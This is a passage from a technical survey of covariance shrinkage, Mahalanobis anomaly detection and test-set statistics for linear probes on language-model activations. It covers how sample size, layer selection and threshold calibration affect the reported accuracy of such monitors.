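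Dua and colleagues' results give little reason to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each cluster when class labels are available. On X-ray images with altered brightness, the average AUROC was 0.821 for Lee and colleagues' method, 0.817 for eight clusters with separate covariances, and 0.820 for an average over different numbers of clusters. The advantage of clustering is that it doesn't need class labels.

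### Does relative Mahalanobis distance fix sampling error?

Ren and colleagues noticed that the plain distance often misses anomalies that resemble ordinary inputs. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background distance:

RMDₖ(x) = D²ₖ(x) − D²₀(x)

D²ₖ is the distance to class k, computed with the shared within-class covariance, and D²₀ uses a single mean and covariance matrix fitted to all the data without class labels. The anomaly score is the smallest RMDₖ over the classes.

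The paper illustrates the problem with a simulation in 1,024 dimensions. Two classes differ only in the first entry, where their means are −1 and 1, and every entry has a standard deviation of 0.25. The anomalies have means of −3 and 3 in that entry, 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean. With 20,000 training examples, the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.831, while the relative distance separated the anomalies from the two classes perfectly.

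Sampling error explains almost none of this failure. For s = 8 and d = 1,024, the formula above gives an AUROC of 0.834 with the true Σ and 0.828 with a covariance matrix estimated from 20,000 examples. The plain distance fails because random variation in the other 1,023 entries hides the signal in the first entry.

The subtraction works because the background covariance matrix equals the within-class covariance matrix plus a term for the spread of the class means. With K classes, that term has rank at most K − 1. Everything else in the two distances cancels, including much of the noise from S⁻¹, so the score depends on at most K − 1 weighted sums of the activation's entries, the same sums that linear discriminant analysis uses to tell the classes apart.

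The method therefore cannot detect anomalies that do not move along those directions. If the simulated anomalies had shifted by 8 standard deviations in the second entry, the plain distance would have risen by 64 and the relative distance would have barely changed. With only one class, the two distances are identical and the score is zero for every input, so a developer with a single unlabelled set of ordinary prompts cannot use the method without modifying it.

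The remaining sums still depend on S⁻¹, and their weights deviate from the true directions as a probe's do. Consistent with this, *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the relative distance becomes less effective in high dimensions, where correlations are hard to estimate.

On real data, the relative distance helped most when the network had not been trained for the task. For detecting out-of-scope user requests in the CLINC benchmark with BERT, an early language model, the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.755 and the relative distance 0.920. Fine-tuning BERT on the benchmark raised these to 0.979 and 0.976. Fine-tuning does not change the number of dimensions, so a high γ is unlikely to be the main reason for the original gap. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes features that do not distinguish the classes.

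### Two recent covariance corrections

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, adjust the covariance matrix for each input to counteract outliers in the training data, which make some variances too large. They take the part of the input's activation that lies in the directions of least variance and subtract its outer product from the covariance, which lowers the variance along that part. In tests on seven image models, the method beat earlier ones in most cases.

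Sampling error instead makes small variances too small, so this correction does not address it. The correction also relies on the directions of least variance, which are among the hardest to estimate from a small sample.

Robinson and Latimer do target sampling error. They keep the eigenvectors of S but replace the reciprocals of its eigenvalues. They choose the new values to maximise the rise in score that an anomaly causes, divided by the standard deviation of ordinary scores. This form of shrinkage requires an assumption about where anomalies lie, for example that they are equally likely in every direction or that they vary in the same way as ordinary inputs.

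For Gaussian data, they prove that as d and n grow with γ fixed below 1, the method's detection rate approaches the best that any such replacement can achieve. When d exceeds n, they also give every zero eigenvalue the same positive weight, so that movement outside the span of the sample counts again, though they describe this case as a significant challenge.

At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, their method detected up to 50% more than the leading alternatives. It only matched the best alternative at detecting people moving from wireless signals recorded in a laboratory. Robinson and Latimer suspect that the recordings were not independent, which would make the effective sample smaller than the number of reference measurements.

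## Theory: what shrinkage repairs and what it cannot

Linear shrinkage replaces the estimated covariance matrix S with a weighted average of S and a multiple of the identity matrix:

(1 − ρ)S + ρmI

Here m is the average variance, trace S/d, and the strength ρ lies between 0 and 1. Shrinkage keeps the eigenvectors of S and changes each eigenvalue ℓ to (1 − ρ)ℓ + ρm, so large eigenvalues fall towards the average and small ones rise. In the worked case with Σ = I, the eigenvalues of S run from 0.09 to 2.91. A strength of 0.5 narrows that range to 0.54–1.96, and the largest weight in the inverse drops from nearly 12 to 1.84. Any eigenvalue of zero becomes ρm, so the shrunk matrix has an inverse even when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

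A ridge, which adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue, has the same effect on a monitor as shrinkage. Dividing the shrunk matrix by 1 − ρ gives S + λI with λ = ρm/(1 − ρ), and this rescaling does not change a probe's direction or the order in which a Mahalanobis detector ranks inputs. The two methods differ only in how the developer chooses ρ or λ.

### The Ledoit–Wolf strength

The standard choice comes from Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*. They look for the ρ that minimises the expected squared error of the matrix, added up over all its entries and written ‖·‖². If m is the true average variance, the error of the shrunk matrix is ρ(mI − Σ) + (1 − ρ)(S − Σ). The first part is a fixed bias and the second averages to zero, so their cross term vanishes:

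expected error = ρ²‖Σ − mI‖² + (1 − ρ)² E‖S − Σ‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

ρ = E‖S − Σ‖² / (E‖S − Σ‖² + ‖Σ − mI‖²)

The numerator is the sampling error of S. The denominator, E‖S − mI‖², is the total spread of the sample eigenvalues around their average. The best strength is therefore the share of the spread due to sampling error, and shrinking by this amount reduces the expected squared error by the same share.

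For Gaussian data, the sampling error is (trace Σ² + (trace Σ)²)/n, and the true spread is trace Σ² − (trace Σ)²/d. Dividing both by trace Σ² leaves a formula in the effective dimension r:

ρ = A/(A + 1 − r/d), where A = (1 + r)/n

Chen, Wiesel and colleagues (2009), in *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation*, derive an exact version that also allows for the error in m, and it differs only by terms of order 1/d. With r = 100 and d = 4,096, the formula gives these strengths:

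| Examples | Strength ρ | Equivalent ridge, as a multiple of the average variance | Share of total variance at which a direction's weight halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.51 | 1.04 | 0.025% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.0025% |
| 8,192 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.00025% |

With 100 examples, S has 99 nonzero eigenvalues, which average 41m. Shrinkage lowers that average to 21m and raises the other 3,997 eigenvalues from zero to 0.51m.

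The last column shows which signals shrinkage could weaken. Shrinkage halves the weight of a direction whose variance equals the equivalent ridge, relative to directions with large variance. A truth direction with 1% of the variance is far above this level at every sample size in the table.

Developers can estimate ρ without knowing r or holding out any data. The total spread is ‖S − mI‖². To estimate the sampling error, Ledoit and Wolf treat each centred example x as providing its own estimate of the covariance matrix, xxᵀ. They average the squared distances between these estimates and S, then divide by n. They prove, without assuming Gaussian data, that the resulting shrinkage strength becomes as good as the ideal one as d and n grow together. For Gaussian data, Chen and colleagues improve on this estimate, mainly when n is much smaller than d.

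Both estimates assume independent examples. If 8,192 prompts built from templates carry only as much information as 2,400 independent ones, the true sampling error is about 3.4 times the calculated value. At r = 100, the developer would use a strength of about 0.012 instead of the correct 0.04.

### Other ways to stabilise the inverse

To choose a fixed ridge λ, the developer must already know what counts as a small variance. Activations differ in scale between layers, so the same λ can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. It is safer to set λ as a multiple of m.

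A diagonal estimate, the basis of Bickel and Levina's independence rule, ignores all covariances. Ledoit and Wolf warn that a structure imposed without prior knowledge will usually be wrong and can produce an estimate that barely resembles the true matrix. A milder option is to shrink S towards its own diagonal, which preserves differences in variance between entries, unlike shrinking towards mI. Jiang, So and colleagues did this in *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) to steer Llama3-8B towards truthful answers. They had fewer than ten answers per question and 4,096 dimensions, so they assumed that all questions share one covariance matrix and pooled the answers to estimate it. Shrinking towards the diagonal protects a low-variance signal in a single entry, but not one that depends on a precise balance between many high-variance entries.

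Nonlinear shrinkage also keeps the eigenvectors of S but moves each eigenvalue by its own amount. The ideal replacement for the eigenvalue of a sample eigenvector u is uᵀΣu, the true variance along u. This is not the corresponding true eigenvalue, because u itself points in a slightly wrong direction. Ledoit and Wolf (2022), in *The Power of (Non-)Linear Shrinking*, give a formula that estimates it from the sample eigenvalues alone. For γ below 1, an eigenvalue x becomes

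x / ((πγx f(x))² + (1 − γ − γx h(x))²)

where f is the density of the sample eigenvalues and h(x) is the integral of f(t)/(t − x) over all t, with the singularity at t = x handled symmetrically. The function h measures whether most of the nearby eigenvalues lie above or below x. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law for Σ = I, the formula returns exactly 1 for every eigenvalue.

Ledoit and Wolf give an example with 4,000 dimensions and 18,000 examples, where 2,500 of the true eigenvalues are 0.8 and 1,500 are 2. Linear shrinkage moves every sample eigenvalue towards the average of 1.25, so it moves a sample eigenvalue of 1.1 up. Nonlinear shrinkage moves it down, towards the cluster at 0.8 that it probably came from. As a rule of thumb, they recommend the nonlinear method when the number of examples and the number of dimensions both exceed 50. The version with an explicit formula can handle 10,000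 dimensions. They exclude cases where the dimensions vastly outnumber the examples, which include many probes with about a hundred labelled prompts.

### Keeping only the leading components

Projection keeps only the k directions of greatest variance. It assumes that the property of interest lies mostly in those directions and that the sample is large enough to find them.

Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, work out when this pays. In their model, a developer finds the leading components from unlabelled data and then fits a linear regression on separate labelled data. Every direction has variance 1 except one, which has a larger variance q. In the limit of large d and n, the leading sample component has no overlap with that direction unless d/n is below (q − 1)². Above this sample size, the squared cosine between them is

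(1 − γ/(q − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(q − 1))

For q = 3 and d = 4,096, the first 1,024 unlabelled examples provide no information about the direction. With 8,192 examples, the squared cosine is 0.70.

The best number of components depends on how much labelled and unlabelled data there is. With little of both, the components are too inaccurate to justify discarding any. With plenty of unlabelled data but few labels, keeping only a few components works best. With many labels, the regression can estimate all the weights, so it needs little or no compression.

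Njaradi and colleagues found a similar pattern in sentiment probes trained on the Pythia language models. With 2,000 labels, models that had trained for longer benefited from stronger compression, and with larger labelled sets, keeping more components always helped. But with about 100 labels, the best number of components was high again. They attribute this to weak alignment between sentiment and the directions of greatest variance, so projection is least dependable for developers with the fewest labels. They chose the number of components by validation accuracy, so a developer with 100 labels would need validation data as well.

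### A better covariance matrix can make a worse monitor

The Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage strength minimises the overall error in the estimate of Σ, but monitors use the inverse of that estimate along particular directions. Shrinkage can therefore make the estimate more accurate overall while the inverse remains inaccurate along those directions.

Suppose an activation has 100 entries. The first 99 have variance 1, and the last has variance 0.0001, or a standard deviation of 0.01. Anomalous inputs shift the last entry by 0.2, which is 20 standard deviations. With 1,000 examples, γ is only 0.1, and a Mahalanobis detector without shrinkage separates the anomalies almost perfectly.

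The effective dimension here is 99 out of 100, so Σ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the Ledoit–Wolf formula gives ρ = 0.91. Shrinking by this amount reduces the expected squared error of the covariance matrix by 91%, but also raises the variance assigned to the last entry from 0.0001 to 0.9. The anomaly now adds 0.04/0.9, or about 0.04, to a squared distance whose standard deviation is about 14, so the AUROC falls to 0.50.

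A probe fails in the same way. If two classes differ only in the last entry, by 0.03, the best possible accuracy is 93%. Discriminant analysis on 1,000 examples reaches 92% without shrinkage but 50% with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which puts so little weight on the last entry that noise in the other 99 entries of the class means dominates the score.

Ledoit and Wolf note that when Σ has eigenvalues near zero and γ is not negligible, their estimate has a smaller ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue than the true matrix. This is an advantage for many uses, but here the tiny variance was real and carried the whole signal.

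The formula can also set the shrinkage strength too low. Suppose one direction has a variance of 10,000 and the other 4,095 have a variance of 1, a more extreme version of what Quemy found in the middle layers of the Qwen models. The dominant direction accounts for nearly all of the squared error, and its variance is easy to estimate, so with 8,192 examples the formula gives ρ = 0.0004. The equivalent ridge is 0.001, which barely changes the sample eigenvalues in the other directions. They still run from 0.09 to 2.91. If the classes differ along those directions with s = 2, the probe's accuracy stays at 72%, whereas a ridge of 10 would raise it to 79%.

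Nonlinear shrinkage handles both examples because it treats an isolated eigenvalue separately from the rest. In the first, it would ideally assign the last entry a variance of about 0.00011, so the anomaly would remain obvious. In the second, it would bring the 4,095 ordinary eigenvalues close to 1. *Quadratic shrinkage for large covariance matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2022) gives a more general reason to prefer it by showing that the same nonlinear formula is optimal for the squared error of Σ and for two other measures of error that involve the inverse. Stein's loss, however, leads to a different formula. All these measures add up errors over the whole matrix, regardless of where a particular signal lies.

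No method that keeps the sample eigenvectors can recover low-variance directions that the sample doesn't span. Linear and nonlinear shrinkage both give all these directions the same variance, although the true variances may differ by a factor of hundreds.

### Choosing the penalty for classification error

A developer who has labels can choose the ridge penalty λ that classifies best and ignore the error in estimating Σ. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015) shows how the accuracy of a ridge-penalised discriminant probe, w = (S + λI)⁻¹v, depends on λ. The analysis assumes two Gaussian classes of equal size with the same Σ, and a random difference between the class means that is equally likely to lie in any direction.

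Their formula needs only the eigenvalues of S and the distance between the class means. Let M and M₂ be the averages of 1/(ℓ + λ) and 1/(ℓ + λ)² over all d eigenvalues, and let

V = γM + (1 − γ)/λ

V₂ = γM₂ + (1 − γ)/λ²

With a = ‖δ‖²/4, the accuracy in the limit of large d and n is

Φ(aλMV / √(a(V − λV₂)/γ + V₂/V² − 1))

A developer can estimate ‖δ‖² by subtracting the noise term from ‖v‖², then compute this accuracy for a range of λ and choose the λ that maximizes it.

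To compare with the Ledoit–Wolf strength, we use the worked case of d = 4,096 and n = 8,192 and assume half the directions have variance 1.9 and half have variance 0.1. We set s = 3, so the best possible accuracy is 93%.

| Ridge λ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (no shrinkage) | 83% |
| 0.035 (best) | 85% |
| 0.62 (Ledoit–Wolf) | 74% |
| Very large (difference of means) | 64% |

The Ledoit–Wolf ridge of 0.62 is nearly 18 times too strong for this probe and makes it less accurate than it is without shrinkage. Most of the class separation lies in the directions with variance 0.1, and the ridge largely removes the advantage of their low variance.

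A little shrinkage helps far more when n is close to d. With Σ = I, n = d and s = 2, discriminant analysis without a penalty performs at chance. A ridge penalty of 0.1 raises accuracy to 69%, and a penalty of 1 raises it to 74%, close to the 76% that the difference of means reaches. Dobriban and Wager simulated a harder case with 500 examples in 500 dimensions, where each entry correlates with its neighbours. When the correlations were strong, a small penalty did well, while no penalty and a very large one both did poorly.

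They found no simple rule for choosing λ. The best λ depends on all the eigenvalues, and in one of their examples it rises as the class difference grows, the opposite of what happens in ridge regression. They also compared two covariance matrices with similar ratios of largest to smallest eigenvalue and the same best possible error of 1%, and one was much harder for the penalised probe than the other.

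The formula's assumption about the class difference may not hold for monitors. A concept such as deception may lie mostly in high-variance directions, or mostly in low-variance ones, and the formula would then recommend the wrong λ. Comparing several values of λ on held-out labelled examples avoids the assumption. In the 100-entry example, even a small validation set would reveal the gap between 92% and 50%. A ridge may also not be the best kind of correction, since Dobriban and Wager call it merely a heuristic for classification. *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization on Covariance Inverse* (2025) drops the ridge and adjusts the inverse covariance matrix directly by gradient descent, but this brings back many of the free parameters that shrinkage was meant to control.

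None of this helps when the developer of a Mahalanobis detector has no examples of anomalies. Any choice of λ then implies a guess about where anomalies lie, as Robinson and Latimer's method makes explicit.

### Taking the covariance from unlabelled activations

Labeled examples are hard to get, but a developer can record unlabeled activations from ordinary traffic in almost any quantity. If both classes have the same covariance matrix, the developer can estimate it from those activations and needs labels only to estimate the class means.

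Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled examples in 4,096 dimensions, half from each class, and s = 4, so the best possible accuracy is 98%. If Σ = I, a discriminant probe that uses the pseudo-inverse reaches 73% with the labelled data alone. Estimating S from 40,960 unlabelled negatives raises this to 91% for any Σ. More unlabelled data could add only one more percentage point, because the rest of the gap to 98% comes from error in the estimated class means.

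The unlabelled data must contain few positives. A mixture of classes has extra variance along the line between their means, so the inverse covariance gives less weight to the direction that the probe needs. In this example, accuracy falls from 91% to 89% if 1% of the unlabelled inputs are positive, and to 64% if half are. Accuracy falls because the lower weight reduces the signal in the estimated means but not their noise. If the means were known exactly, the mixture would only rescale the probe's weights.

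Estimating the covariance from a different source of data can produce a worse probe than ignoring covariance. In the two-entry example from the start, the variances were 4 and 0.25, and adjusting for them raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.94. If the unlabelled texts came from a source where the two variances were swapped, the adjusted probe would have an AUROC of 0.76. Collecting more of those texts would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong matrix. Njaradi and colleagues find the same dependence for projection, where compression helps less as the main directions of the unlabelled and labelled data diverge.

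Mahalanobis detectors are even more sensitive. If inputs in deployment have 10% more variance in every direction than the data used to estimate the covariance matrix, their average squared distance in 4,096 dimensions rises from 4,096 to about 4,506. A threshold meant to flag 5% of inputs would then flag more than 99%, however large the original sample. The mismatch can arise even with the same kind of text. A developer who estimates S from single tokens but monitors averages over whole prompts has the wrong covariance matrix, because averaging removes much of the variation between tokens.

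### Which kinds of trust improve

Shrinkage mainly brings a monitor closer to the best accuracy its layer allows, provided the shrinkage strength suits the signal. It can't raise that limit, and it doesn't remove the noise in the class means.

Shrinkage also makes a probe's direction more reproducible. In the worked case with Σ = I and s = 2, the cosine between two discriminant probes from separate samples is only 0.33. A very strong ridge raises it to 0.67. But a ridge can make probes agree more while making them less accurate, for example by suppressing a low-variance signal in both. Shrinkage doesn't help a steering vector, which doesn't use the covariance matrix.

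Even with shrinkage, the reliability of a reported accuracy depends on the test data. In the worked case, a very strong ridge narrows the gap between the probe's training accuracy and true accuracy from 24 points (96% and 72%) to 10 points (89% and 79%), but the training figure is still misleading.

Even with shrinkage, thresholds need to be set on data not used for fitting. In the worked case, with a ridge equal to the average variance, the fitting examples have an average squared distance of about 1,800, while new ordinary inputs average 2,300 with a standard deviation of about 53. A threshold that flags 5% of the fitting examples would therefore flag practically every new ordinary input. Shrinkage also cannot correct a threshold set on prompts unlike those in use, as Tehabsim and colleagues' threshold probably was.

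## Theory: how many test examples a reported error rate needs

Once a developer fixes a monitor's weights, the monitor turns each new input into a single score, so the number of dimensions no longer affects how precisely a test measures its performance. The discriminant probe in the worked case classifies 72% of new inputs correctly. On 100 test inputs, its measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.72 × 0.28/100), or 4.5 percentage points. A probe with ten dimensions and the same true accuracy would have the same standard error. This holds only if the test inputs are independent and held out.

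### The sampling error of AUROC

A monitor whose scores are unrelated to the labels has a true AUROC of 0.5, but its measured AUROC varies from one test set to the next. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, the standard deviation is

√((n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12 × n₊ × n₋))

*Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020) takes this formula from the Mann–Whitney test, a rank test whose statistic is a rescaled AUROC. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the AUROC of a useless monitor has a standard deviation of 0.058, so it scores above 0.6 about 4% of the time.

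With 10 positives and 1,000 negatives, the standard deviation is 0.092, although the test set is ten times larger. If there were unlimited negatives, the share of them that each positive outscores would be known exactly. For a useless monitor, that share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. The AUROC is the average share over the ten positives, so its standard deviation would be √(1/120), or 0.091. Collecting more than 1,000 negatives would therefore barely reduce the standard deviation, because the size of the rarer class limits how small it can get.

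The measured AUROC usually varies less when the monitor works. Cortes and Mohri, in *Confidence Intervals for the Area Under the ROC Curve*, give the general formula for a true AUROC of A:

variance = (A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(P₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(P₂ − A²)) / (n₊n₋)

P₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore a random negative, and P₂ is the probability that a random positive outscores two random negatives. Both are 1/3 at chance, which gives the earlier formula. Their values depend on the distribution of the scores, but the variance never exceeds A(1 − A) divided by the size of the smaller class.

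| Positives | Negatives | SD at AUROC 0.5 | SD at AUROC 0.9, Gaussian scores | Largest possible SD at AUROC 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.058 | 0.030 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.092 | 0.048 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.013 |

Cortes and Mohri consider the largest possible value too loose for practical use. With few positives, though, the assumed distribution matters a lot. For 10 positives and 1,000 negatives, assuming exponential scores, as is common, gives 0.065 instead of 0.048.

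Comparing two monitors takes more data than measuring one. If two probes have AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.95 on separate test sets of 50 positives and 50 negatives, the gap is only about 1.4 standard deviations. Testing both on the same inputs usually helps, because inputs hard for one probe tend to be hard for the other, so part of the error cancels when one AUROC is subtracted from the other.

### When a test produces no false alarms

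If a monitor flags a share p of ordinary inputs, the chance that n independent inputs produce no alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that chance is 5%. A test with no alarms in 3,000 ordinary inputs therefore supports a false positive rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence.

If a test on n examples produces no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three and apply it to side effects that no participant in a trial had. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. If a monitor raises no alarms on 100 ordinary inputs, the test only shows that its false alarm rate is below about 3%. At a million requests a day, that would allow up to 30,000 false alarms daily.

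To support a rate below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 inputs with no alarms, 4,700 with one, 6,300 with two or 7,800 with three. The same calculation applies to missed detections. A monitor that catches all 40 positives in a test could still miss up to 7% of positives in use.

Prompts built from shared templates weaken the guarantee. With the group size of 25 and correlation of 0.1 from Kaur's example, 3,000 prompts are equivalent to only about 880 independent ones, which raises the limit from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%.

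### How far a threshold can miss its target

A threshold set on held-out ordinary scores gives the intended false positive rate on average, but the rate from any particular set of scores can be too high or too low. If a developer uses the highest of 100 ordinary scores as the threshold, the actual false positive rate averages 1%, but it exceeds 2.9% about one time in twenty.

If a monitor's scores are continuous and the threshold is the k-th highest of n ordinary scores, the false positive rate exactly follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution with mean k/(n + 1), whatever the distribution of the scores. This is because the share of all ordinary inputs that would score higher than a randomly drawn ordinary input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the threshold's false positive rate is the k-th smallest of n such shares.

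| Target rate | Ordinary scores | Threshold | True rate, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 10th highest | 2.7–7.7% |
| 1% | 100 | highest | 0.05–2.95% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10th highest | 0.54–1.57% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100th highest | 0.84–1.17% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10th highest | 0.05–0.16% |

The relative error is about 1/√k, where k is the number of scores at or above the threshold. It is about 32% with ten such scores and about 10% with a hundred. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 held-out examples for most purposes, based on a target error rate of 10%, for which the true rate typically falls between 8% and 12%. A monitor with a target of 0.1% would need about 100,000 ordinary inputs for the same relative precision.

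Developers who need to limit the true rate, not just its average, can raise the threshold. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee covers only the mean of the Beta distribution, while the tail gives the probability of drawing a bad set of scores. With 1,000 ordinary scores, setting the threshold at the fifth highest instead of the tenth keeps the true rate below 1% with 95% confidence. This also lowers the average rate to 0.5%, so the monitor misses more detections.

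The Beta distribution also shows that the small calibration set cannot explain why Tehabsim and colleagues' probes flagged at least 12% of real users' prompts. If those prompts had the same score distribution as the 200 curated ones, there would be less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a 5% threshold having a true rate of at least 12%.

### The best of 32 layers

Developers often train a probe at every layer and report the one with the best test result. If none of 32 layers contains any signal and their errors are independent, the highest AUROC averages 2.07 standard deviations above 0.5. With 50 positive and 50 negative test examples, the average is about 0.62, and the best layer would exceed about 0.67 one time in twenty.

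| Positives | Negatives | Average AUROC of the best of 32 useless layers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.54 |

Trying more options increases the bias only slowly. Trying ten settings at each of the 32 layers would raise the first figure from 0.62 to 0.67. Selection also inflates the results of monitors that work. If 32 independent layers all had a true AUROC of 0.9, the best would score roughly 0.95 on 50 positives and 50 negatives.

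Real layers are correlated, because each one adds to the output of the one before. If the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ, the average excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, the best of 32 useless layers averages 0.54 instead of 0.62. Correlation doesn't remove the error that all layers share, so an easy test set still raises every layer's score, including the best one's.

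According to *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017), the bias also depends on the sample size and on how much better the truly best option is than the rest. When one layer is much better than the others, it is usually selected because it is better rather than by luck, so there is little bias.

### Nested validation

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on a separate validation set and score only that layer on the test set. The validation score of the winning layer is still too high, so the developer has to report the test score.

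With too few examples for three separate sets, a developer can use nested cross-validation:

1. Divide the data into, say, five parts and set one aside as the outer test set.
2. Split the other four parts repeatedly into training and validation data, and use the validation results to choose the layer, the penalty and any other settings.
3. Refit the chosen probe on all four parts and score it once on the outer test set.
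4. Repeat with each of the other parts as the test set, and average the five results.

The average measures the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, which may differ between rounds. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) warns that nested cross-validation cannot correct for wrong labels, unrepresentative data or related examples in both the training and test data of the outer split.

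Five outer and five inner rounds over 32 layers require 800 fits, plus five refits, which is practical for linear probes on stored activations. For slower models, *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) estimates the bias from the expected maximum of several noisy results, as in the calculation for 32 layers. This takes seconds or minutes. Developers can also avoid tuning by fixing the settings in advance. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (2016) found that sensible defaults can do better than nested tuning.

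*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose among 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data alone, keeping matched pairs together. This choice therefore could not inflate the results on the evaluation sets.

Picking the best layer directly would have caused no visible inflation in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026), which trained probes on a language model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether it would solve a programming task. There were 444 tasks, and each activation had 2,560 dimensions. The eight layers tested had nearly identical cross-validated AUROCs, from 0.873 to 0.878. Over 50 random outer splits, the nested procedure chose each layer at least twice, and its average test AUROC was 0.881.

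Di Cicco reports a 95% margin of ±0.008 for that average, which understates the uncertainty about how well the probe would do on new tasks, because the 50 splits reuse the same 444 tasks and so are not independent tests. The model solved 178 of those tasks and failed 266. With these counts and Gaussian scores, the general formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.016, or a margin of ±0.03.

Selection had a larger effect in models of electrical brain recordings. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) tested six models, each with trained and random weights, on three benchmarks, for 36 comparisons. Choosing the layer by test score instead of validation score raised the result by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most. In nine comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the output layer only because the layer was chosen by test score.

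The average increase was 0.075 on the benchmark with the smallest test set (159 recordings from four people), compared with 0.016 and 0.011 on the other two, which had 1,152 and 2,600 recordings. Not all of the increase is bias, because a layer chosen using a small validation set can really be worse, which also widens the gap.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) offers weaker evidence that selection is harmless. It compared nested cross-validation with ordinary cross-validation in two language models and found differences of +0.005 and −0.026. But the ordinary version was fixed at eight dimensions, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of a developer picking the best test result.

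### Small test sets in brain imaging

Brain imaging has a longer history of the same problem, because each scan has thousands of measurements and most studies have few participants. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) found a median sample size of 89 across 642 studies. Varoquaux estimates from experiments and simulations that a measured accuracy has a margin of error of about ±15 percentage points with 30 examples, ±10 with 100, ±6 with 300 and ±3 with 1,000.

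Varoquaux also showed that, because of this uncertainty, choosing among analyses can inflate the reported accuracy. The data were brain scans of one person looking at faces and places. Varoquaux reversed the labels in every other session, so that the true accuracy should be 50%, and ran almost 50 standard analyses. With all 12 sessions, accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. With four sessions, the best analysis reached 71%.

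Flint, Cearns and colleagues separated the effects of training set size and test set size in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (2021). They had scans of 1,868 people, half of them with depression, and 58,255 measurements per scan. A classifier trained and tested on the full dataset was 61% accurate.

To study test size, they trained one classifier on 1,254 people and tested it on many random subsets of a separate group of 300. Accuracies ranged from 35% to 95% with 20 people per test (standard deviation 10 points), and from 51% to 79% with 100 (standard deviation 4 points). The ordinary formula for a proportion, which doesn't include the number of measurements (here 58,255), predicts almost the same spread once it is adjusted for drawing the subsets from only 300 people.

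They then varied the training size from 4 to 150 and kept the test set at 300. Small training sets made some classifiers worse but did not lead to systematic overestimates. With 20 training examples, the highest accuracy was 69%.

Small test sets produce results that are too low as often as too high, but the published ones tend to be too high. Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, found that small schizophrenia studies reached accuracies of 90% or more, while the best results were below 70% in studies with more than 150 people per group. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* reports a correlation between sample size and accuracy of −0.41 for established schizophrenia and −0.59 for first-episode psychosis. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, which covers more than imaging,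 reports a weaker correlation of −0.22 across 209 results.

Schnack and Kahn attribute the decline to more varied patients in larger studies. Flint and colleagues drew all their samples from the same pool and still saw accuracies of up to 95%, so differences in patient variety aren't needed to explain very high accuracies in small studies. Selective publication would then remove many of the low results. But the surveys compare studies that also differ in patients, scanners and methods, so they cannot show how much each cause contributes.

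Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, tried to correct for the bias. Their model assumes that repeated use of test data adds a bias proportional to 1/√n and that teams publish only results above a threshold. They fitted this model to published accuracies and compared the estimated limit for each disorder with a later large study.

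| Disorder | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Large study | People or scans in large study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

The first two results agree with the model. For autism, Saidi and colleagues suggest that the large study's classifier could have been improved, but their correction may also have been too small.

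### From brain scans to activations

The formulas for sampling error apply unchanged to activations if the examples are independent. Like scans from one person, prompts from the same template or conversation are not independent of each other, so a large number of either may contain only a few independent cases.

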